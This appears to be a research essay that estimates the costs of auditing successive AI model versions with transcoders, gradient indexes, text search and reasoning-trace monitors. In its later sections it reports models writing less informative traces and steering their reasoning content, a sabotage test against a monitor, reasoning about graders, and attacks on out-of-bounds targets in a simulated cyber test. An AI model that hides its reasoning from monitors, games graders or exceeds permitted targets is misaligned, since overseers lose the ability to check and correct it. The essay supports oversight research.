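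Standard crosscoders describe activations, so they can't replace a transcoder in an attribution graph. They are most useful for deciding which old explanations to redo. If a refusal depended on features that appear unchanged in the crosscoder, the auditor might postpone that case and start with the new features.

### Curvature and stored gradients

Curvature factors and stored gradients are specific to the checkpoint at which the auditor computed them. Li and colleagues call their gradient index reusable because it serves successive batches of queries, but every batch must concern the same checkpoint. Only the random projection matrices are independent of the weights, and generating them takes almost no computation.

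A fine-tuned model may not need a new index of its pretraining data, however. Bao and colleagues treat pretraining and fine-tuning as two stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to where pretraining left them, and represent this with a penalty of strength α on the distance between the two. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining passage z on the fine-tuned model's answer is then

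−∇f(θ₁)ᵀ (H₁ + αI)⁻¹ H₀⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

where θ₀ and H₀ are the weights and curvature after pretraining, and θ₁ and H₁ are those after fine-tuning. The gradient of the passage uses only θ₀. An auditor could compute those gradients once for the base model and use them for every fine-tuned version. Each version would need a new curvature fit on its own fine-tuning data, which by the earlier estimate takes about 31 H100-hours for a model with 35 billion weights. The index for a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $5.6 million, could stay as it is.

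This is an inference from the formula. Bao and colleagues select a few candidates for each question and score only those, and nobody seems to have combined their method with a stored index. The assumption behind the method also becomes less plausible the further training moves the weights. In long RL, the model learns from text it has just written and from the rewards for that text, so there is no fixed set of examples on which to measure H₁. Each additional stage of training adds another curvature term to the formula, and the approximation errors in the terms can build up.

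Continued pretraining changes the corpus as well as the weights. Suppose a developer trains the model on 15 trillion tokens and later on 1 trillion new ones. If the auditor keeps the old index entries and treats the new text as a second stage, only the new tokens have to be indexed, at a cost of about $370,000. If the old entries are too inaccurate, the auditor has to index all 16 trillion tokens at the new checkpoint. That costs $5.9 million, slightly more than the original index.

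Some attribution methods, such as TracIn, estimate influence by summing gradient similarities over several checkpoints from the training run. If the new version continues from the old one, the gradients stored at the old checkpoint still belong in the sum, and the auditor only has to add gradients for later checkpoints. The auditor also has to keep the old weights, because each new question needs a gradient at every checkpoint in the sum.

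There seem to be no published tests of how quickly an old index goes out of date. As a basic test, an auditor could draw 10,000 passages at random, compute their gradients at the new checkpoint, and check whether the old and new scores rank them in a similar order. For a 35-billion-weight model, this would take only about 0.6 H100-hours by the earlier estimate. A high correlation would suggest that the old index still ranks the corpus well in general, but it would be weaker evidence about the few top-ranked passages, which are the ones an auditor reads.

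An auditor might also avoid refitting by training or borrowing a small proxy model with the same training data, indexing the corpus with its gradients, and using the results for every version of the large model. The gradient pass for a proxy with 1 billion weights would take about one-seventieth of the compute needed for a model with 70 billion. The shutdown example from Grosse and colleagues suggests that a proxy might miss the influences that matter most in a large model, since their small model's top passages matched the answer only in wording.

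### Searching the text instead

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids the problem because it doesn't use the model's weights. It searches the training data for word-for-word matches to parts of a model's answer. Its index is a sorted list of positions in the corpus, so it can find any phrase quickly. The same index works for a model of any size trained on that corpus. When a developer adds new documents, the auditor can index those separately and search both indexes.

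The refit share is therefore close to zero for light fine-tuning and for a new base model trained on the same text. In the example with 1 trillion extra tokens, it is about 0.07. There is also little to prove, since anyone can open the document and check for the phrase.

A text search shows where the model could have seen a passage but, unlike an influence function, not whether the passage affected the answer. For the refusal about Michael Batkin, the search might return thousands of dialogues that contain the same polite apology, without indicating which ones taught the model to decline. It would also miss a passage that expressed the same idea in other words. The search may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model copied a paragraph or repeated a published claim. For finding the cause of a disposition, such as a tendency to refuse, a text match is at best a starting point.

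OLMoTrace also depends on access to the training corpus. Outside auditors can build its index for open models like OLMo, whose developers publish their training data, but most commercial developers do not publish theirs.

### Monitors for a new model's traces

A monitor's instructions and the problems used to test it are plain text, so both can be reused with any later model, including one with a new architecture. But what the auditor has learned about how well they work applies only to the old model's traces.

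OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were mostly less informative than its predecessor's, so an auditor who carried over an accuracy figure from the previous model would probably have been too confident. The comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't show which part of Astra's training was responsible, or whether a light fine-tune could have the same effect.

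After retraining, an auditor can still use labelled transcripts from the old model to check whether a newer monitor catches everything in them that the previous monitor caught. But the auditor needs new traces and new labels to estimate how often the monitor will miss misbehaviour in the new model, which may phrase its reasoning differently or leave more of it out.

Suppose writing the monitor's instructions and test problems took 200 hours and cost $20,000. By the earlier estimates, a round of tests in 24 environments costs $17,600 and labelling 84 transcripts costs $4,200. The whole setup costs $41,800, of which $21,800 recurs with every version, so the refit share is about 0.5. The share would be lower if the instructions took longer to write.

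If a monitor caught 90% of true cases of a behaviour in the old model, an auditor needs about 200 true cases from each version to have a good chance of noticing a fall to 80%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, finding 200 cases in ordinary use would mean reading 2 million traces, which would cost about $44,000. Using the monitor to find the cases would overstate its catch rate, because the sample would leave out the cases it misses. Tests designed to provoke the behaviour avoid both problems, but the model may not reason in a test as it does in ordinary use.

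### Estimated refit shares

In the table, M marks a value based on a published measurement, I marks one inferred from the method's design or from the arithmetic above, and U means unknown. Each SAE value comes from a single experiment, and the value for light fine-tuning assumes a model like Mistral-7B rather than Gemma v1 2B. For continued pretraining, the table assumes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and then on 1 trillion new ones. The last column gives the cost of checking or remeasuring an old asset for one new version of the model.

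| Asset | Light fine-tuning | Long RL | Continued pretraining | New base model | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer | 0.006 (M) | U | U | 0.5 (M), from a smaller model | Minutes of GPU time |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.03 (I) | U; 0.4 if only late layers change (I) | U | 1 (I) | Minutes of GPU time, plus about $1,000 for ten interventions |
| Feature names | Near 0 after a warm start (I) | U | U | 1 (I) | About $670 for 400 features |
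| Crosscoder for two versions | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | Checks of individual features |
| Curvature factors | 1 (I), for the new data | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | None if refitted |
| Gradient index of pretraining data | 0 (I), with the two-stage formula | U | 0.07 to just over 1 (I) | 1 (I) | About 0.6 H100-hours for 10,000 passages |
| Text-matching index | Near 0 (I) | Near 0 (I) | 0.07 (I) | 0 if the corpus is the same (I) | Almost none |
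| Monitor instructions and test problems | Near 0 (I) | Near 0 (I) | Near 0 (I) | Near 0 (I) | Included in the next row |
| Measured accuracy of a monitor | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) | About $21,800 in the example |

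## Which method gains most from many audits

All three methods have published figures for models of roughly the same size, so we can compare them in a single calculation. The transcoder figures below are for Gemma 2 9B, the gradient-index figures are mostly for OLMo-3-7B, and the trace figures assume a model with 8 billion weights. The goal of each audit is to explain why the model gave one particular answer.

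For circuit tracing, the auditor makes four graphs of 50-token prompts, gets one satisfying explanation and spends four hours reading. With a gradient index, the auditor submits one query on its own and reads the top 20 passages at a minute each. With trace reading, a monitor reads a 10,000-token trace, and then a person spends half an hour reading it. The last row adds resampling, with 100 new continuations from every sentence.

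Setup labour is the least certain input. Nobody seems to publish how many engineering hours it takes to build a transcoder or an index, so the table assumes 200 hours for each, the same figure used earlier for writing a monitor's instructions and tests. Trace reading needs another 42 hours for labelling. Its round of tests costs less than in the earlier example because the auditor can generate a small model's traces on rented GPUs.

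| Method | Setup compute | Setup labour | Compute per audit | Human time per audit | Refit share of setup compute (light fine-tune / new base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | $7,700 | 200 hours | $0.02 | 4 hours | 0.03 / 1 |
| Gradient index, fine-tuning data | $144 | 200 hours | $0.26 | 20 minutes | 1 / 1 |
| Gradient index, 1 trillion pretraining tokens | $46,000 | 200 hours | $18 | 20 minutes | 0 / 1 |
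| Trace reading | $3,400 | 242 hours | $0.02 | 30 minutes | 1 / 1 |
| Trace reading with resampling | $3,400 | 242 hours | $3 | 30 minutes | 1 / 1 |

Dividing the setup by the number of audits and adding the marginal cost gives these averages per audit for the first version, with labour at $100 an hour:

| Method | Compute only: 10 audits | 1,000 | 100,000 | With human time: 10 audits | 1,000 | 100,000 |
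|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | $770 | $7.70 | $0.10 | $3,200 | $430 | $400 |
| Gradient index, fine-tuning data | $15 | $0.40 | $0.26 | $2,000 | $54 | $34 |
| Gradient index, pretraining data | $4,600 | $64 | $18 | $6,700 | $120 | $52 |
| Trace reading | $340 | $3.40 | $0.06 | $2,800 | $78 | $50 |
| Trace reading with resampling | $340 | $6.50 | $3.10 | $2,800 | $81 | $53 |

Only the orders of magnitude in the table are meaningful, because it mixes H100s with H200s, measured times with estimates from FLOP formulas, and hardware rental prices with token prices. If the transcoder trained as inefficiently as the Llama run described earlier, its setup compute would cost about $54,000 instead of $7,700. Storage is extra and costs roughly $14 a month for the fine-tuning index and $1,500 a month for the pretraining index.

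Circuit tracing's average compute cost per audit falls almost 8,000-fold between 10 audits and 100,000. With human time included, the average falls only eightfold and levels off at $400, the price of four hours' reading. The total cost of reading equals the setup cost after about 69 audits, so later audits can reduce the average by less than half. At 100,000 audits, the reading would take 400,000 hours, or 200 people working full-time for a year. Even if readers abandoned hopeless graphs early and needed only 1.5 hours per audit, circuit tracing would still cost about three times as much as reading reasoning traces at that volume.

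Compute for the indexes costs much less per audit when questions arrive in full batches of 1,000. At 100,000 audits, batching lowers that cost to a fifth of a cent per audit for the fine-tuning index and about 50 cents for the pretraining index. When someone also spends 20 minutes on the passages, batching reduces the total cost per audit by less than 1% for the fine-tuning index, but by about a third for the pretraining index.

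### Whether a transcoder repays its setup

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder can take significant effort to train, but argue that this effort is spread over later circuit discovery. They judged the gain in interpretability large enough to justify it. The same argument works for a programme of audits only if the setup serves many behaviours, the model version stays in use, each graph takes little compute to produce and eventually little effort to read, and the explanations are sound.

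The transcoder is reusable because one set of features can produce graphs for arithmetic, refusals and acronyms. But it can't explain some behaviours, and asking more questions about those doesn't help spread its fixed cost. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report in a 2025 survey that error nodes are often so common that they block the important circuits. The relevant K is therefore the number of behaviours the transcoder can explain, which may be far smaller than the number an auditor wants to investigate.

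A graph takes little compute for a short prompt but more for a 10,000-token agent transcript. Even with a limit of 5,000 backward passes, one graph for a transcript of that length takes about half an H100-hour on a 9-billion-weight model. Four graphs therefore cost $4, slightly more than resampling a whole trace of the same length. The survey lists building graphs for contexts of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

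Every figure in the human-time columns depends on the third premise. Another question in the survey is whether language models could interpret attribution graphs, and how good they might become with the right prompting. The cost of tokens would not be the obstacle. If a pruned graph has 300 nodes described in 200 tokens each and 20,000 edges in 10 tokens each, a model reads 260,000 tokens per graph, and four graphs cost about $2 at the earlier prices.

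Someone would still have to check the automatic reader. OpenAI's monitor test used 84 transcripts, and labelling that many graphs by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 84 to 168 hours and add roughly $8,000 to $17,000 to the setup cost. Even so, automation would bring circuit tracing down to about $42 per audit at 1,000 audits and $2.50 at 100,000. Trace reading without the human check would cost about $28 per audit at 1,000 audits and $0.30 at 100,000. So automation could make circuit tracing much cheaper, but not the cheapest method.

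It's also unclear what the labels would measure. People labelling a transcript can often check what the model did, but those labelling a graph are recording an interpretation. The survey suggests a better test: giving a model hidden knowledge or goals and measuring how well different tools uncover them. It also proposes timing the work from when a new behaviour is first seen to when its explanation is validated. This would replace the assumed four hours with a measured time that includes failed attempts.

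When a model version lasts only two months, fewer audits can share the setup, as the release dates below illustrate. Switching to a new method would also end the transcoder's use, even if the model stayed the same, and Ameisen and colleagues think researchers will probably develop something better than CLTs.

The last premise is soundness. Running many audits can make this problem worse, because every graph shares the transcoder's flaws. Lindsey and colleagues describe one such flaw that is easy to miss. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but graphs of addition show features that act like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. The transcoder can match the model's output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model stores numbers. The survey also notes that each graph covers one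 sum, such as 57 + 39, and doesn't directly reveal the model's method for adding any two numbers. Somebody would still have to work out the general rule, even with a thousand correct graphs.

### Whether a gradient index repays its setup

An auditor without an index can search 10,000 filtered candidates instead of sweeping the whole corpus for each question. At the speed measured for OLMo-3-7B, that search costs about 61 cents per question after a $32 curvature fit. Reading the fine-tuning index costs 26 cents per question. The index therefore has the lower total compute cost after about 320 audits, but each later audit saves only 35 cents, while the auditor's reading costs $33. The savings are a weak reason to build the index, and a better one is that it searches every passage, including those a filter would have discarded.

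Batching questions makes the saving larger but weakens the case for storing an index, since an auditor who has every question ready can often manage with a single sweep. An auditor who investigates incidents as they happen needs the index, but usually has one question at a time, and each requires a full reading. The index suits work in between, such as a large set of questions before release followed by batches of new ones afterwards. Li and colleagues note that waiting time matters even after the index has saved more than it took to set up. At almost eight minutes per reading, an auditor could follow up on a result several times in an afternoon.

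Reducing the compute per query also helps little if the retrieved passages are irrelevant. Li and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the top passage for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical or directly corresponding). LoRIF averaged 3.04 on OLMo-3-7B and 2.91 on Apertus-70B, compared with 2.49 and 2.24 for LoGRA. These ratings measure apparent relevance, and a passage can influence an answer without resembling it. But an auditor whose top result is a middling match will probably have to read further.

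The researchers also tested influence directly by training GPT-2 small on 1,024 examples, removing 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time, and retraining the model with 50 random seeds for each removal. The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. A correlation of 0.40 is useful for finding candidates but too weak for an auditor to treat the top-ranked passage as the cause. To confirm a suspected cause, the auditor would have to retrain the model without it, and the marginal costs in the table exclude that retraining.

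A much smaller index wouldn't solve the problem. One alternative to LoRIF stores the model's internal representation of each example and retrieves the most similar ones. For OLMo-3-7B, its index takes up 17 GiB and answers 1,000 queries in seven seconds, whereas LoRIF's takes up 647 GiB and needs 470 seconds. But the smaller index gave worse results. A training step on the passages it retrieved raised the probability of the original answer by only 0.14%, compared with 0.99% for LoRIF.

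### Whether trace reading stays cheap

The cost per audit of trace reading depends much less on how many audits are run. Without the validation, compute would cost about two cents per audit from the first audit. Trace reading scales best when people read only what the monitor flags, but the table doesn't assume they do.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the scale at which this can work. The system card describes replaying 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A monitor graded the misalignment in Astra's new final turns and flagged 34 at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the prices assumed here, reading 54,218 traces by machine would cost $1,200 and reading 34 by hand would cost $1,700, or about five cents per task in total. Real coding traces may well be longer than 10,000 tokens, and the calculation leaves out the computation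 needed to generate them. It also covers only screening, and explaining any of the 34 flagged turns would require a further audit.

The method also needs the traces to remain informative, and results from Astra suggest they may not. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter traces than its predecessor and leaves more of them empty or almost empty. Astra also has far more control over what it writes in them. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose to 16.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and to 60.9% with Astra. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace but still answered correctly.

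An auditor can retrain an outdated transcoder, but no spending on the monitor will recover reasons that the model didn't write down. The trace reader's setup could therefore lose value with each new version of the model, even if every prompt and test problem could be reused.

Those figures alone make the evidence look bleaker than it is. Astra regained most of its lost monitorability at longer trace lengths, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI instructed it to secretly sabotage company services in a test, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. That monitor raised many false alarms, though, and each one takes human time to check. An auditor who expects less informative traces should plan to read actions as well, and to review more flagged cases for each real one.

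Resampling reasoning traces gives stronger evidence about causes than only reading them. If only compute is counted, circuit tracing with the Gemma 2 9B transcoder breaks even with resampling after about 1,400 audits. If human time is included, it never breaks even, because the graphs take 3.5 hours longer to read.

### About sixty days per version

An auditor may have little time to reach such numbers between releases of Anthropic's Opus models. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) dates Opus 4.7 to April 16 and Opus 4.8 to May 28. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, and Reuters (September 2026), in "Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5", reported the next launch on September 22. These dates are 42, 57 and 60 days apart.

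The table divides three break-even numbers by the life of a version. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the last row uses the larger hypothetical transcoder from earlier, which costs $550,000 to train for a model with 27 billion weights. All three rows count only compute.

| Comparison | Break-even, audits per version | Per day over 42 days | Per day over 60 days | Per day over a year |
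|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning index against filtered search | 320 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Transcoder for Gemma 2 9B against resampling | 1,400 | 33 | 23 | 4 |
| Larger hypothetical transcoder against resampling | 54,000 | 1,300 | 900 | 150 |

The break-even numbers against resampling in the last two rows are probably too high, because GPUs generate text much more slowly than assumed. If resampling took ten times as much GPU time, the numbers would fall to about a tenth of those shown. An inefficient training run would raise them again.

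These daily rates apply only if audits stop when a successor appears. Audits may continue longer, since customers can keep using an older model and an investigation can begin months after an incident. On the other hand, the auditor may have other models to cover, and a separate model line needs its own transcoder and index. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, between two Opus releases.

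How much of the setup carries over to a new version depends on how the developer made it, which outsiders can often only guess. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* dates the end of Opus 4.8's training data to before March 21, 2026, while Anthropic gives Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. So Opus 5 must have learned from newer text, but the dates don't show whether Anthropic continued training an old model or started a new one. The transcoder's refit share could be a few per cent in the first case and would be 100% in the second.

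For circuit tracing, updating the transcoder instead of retraining it matters only if reading the graphs becomes much cheaper. Suppose a developer releases six versions of a model in a year and each receives 1,000 audits. Retraining a transcoder of the Gemma 2 9B size for every version would cost a total of $46,000 in compute, and updating it at a refit share of 0.03 would reduce that to about $8,900. Reading the graphs would cost $2.4 million either way.

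Short intervals also leave less time for preparation. Indexing OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data on one GPU takes three days, or 5% of a 60-day life. The higher-quality index for Apertus-70B took 200 hours, or 14% of that life. The time available before a release can be even shorter. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window for alignment testing before making the model available in its internal agentic tools. Training the Gemma 2 9B transcoder in 24 hours would take 160 H100s at the assumed speed and leave no time to read a graph.

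A developer can start earlier than an outside auditor, who has to wait for the model's release. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, so it could in principle train a transcoder on a late snapshot and update it for the final model. At a refit share of 0.03, the update would take about 115 H100-hours, or five GPUs for a day.

### Who shares the setup

Public tools let many people share the fixed cost that a single auditor would otherwise pay. The circuit-tracer library works with published transcoders for several open models, and Neuronpedia makes graphs for users without their own GPUs. Lindsey and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs on the site at the time of their survey. If all of them had used a single CLT for Gemma 2 2B, its $420 training cost would be six cents per graph. The graphs cover several models, but the setup cost per graph is clearly still small.

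Sharing graphs can also reduce the time spent reading them. The survey links to finished graphs that anyone can open, so a second person interested in the same behaviour can start from the first person's interpretation. Someone asking about a different behaviour still faces several hours of work.

The public transcoders are mostly for small models, and according to the survey, the mechanisms found in them are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An auditor of a closed commercial model can't use one of these transcoders, because its features come from a different network. Training a new one requires the model's activations, which outsiders don't have. A gradient index requires the training data as well. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 5 as a proprietary mix, so only the company could build such an index, even if many outside auditors wanted to share the cost.

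Some developers publish a model's weights but withhold its training data, so outsiders can train a transcoder but cannot index the corpus. Li and colleagues could index the fine-tuning data for OLMo and Apertus because both developers had released it.

Traces are easier to share, but outsiders don't always get them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Lack of access limited that comparison, and a larger budget wouldn't have changed this.

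### What developers use on released models

OpenAI relies heavily on traces for Astra. Its monitor for external tool use reads the reasoning alongside the actions. The company also read traces to grade the simulated coding tasks, to measure how often Astra suspected a test, and to look for reasoning about how a grader would judge it. The UK AI Security Institute also used traces and found that Astra often considered which targets were out of bounds in a simulated cybersecurity test and sometimes attacked them anyway.

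In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs, the output of circuit tracing, as practical tools in its alignment assessment. It also tried sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Developers can therefore use attribution graphs in a release assessment, but Anthropic describes experimental use, not thousands of routine audits.

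The card for Opus 5 has sections on monitoring during internal use, a review of training data and white-box analyses of the model's internals. The headings alone don't show that Anthropic used influence functions or attribution graphs, because a team can review training data by searching or reading it, and many white-box methods don't need a transcoder.

A developer's choice of method doesn't show what it thought of the price. OpenAI says it deployed external monitoring of Astra, despite the computation required, because it gives visibility into model behaviour and an added layer of protection. Because Astra's traces have become less informative, the company is also investigating methods based on activation monitoring, which reads a model's internal state instead of its text. If these methods need a detector fitted to each model version, they would have a higher refit share than the trace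 reading they might replace.
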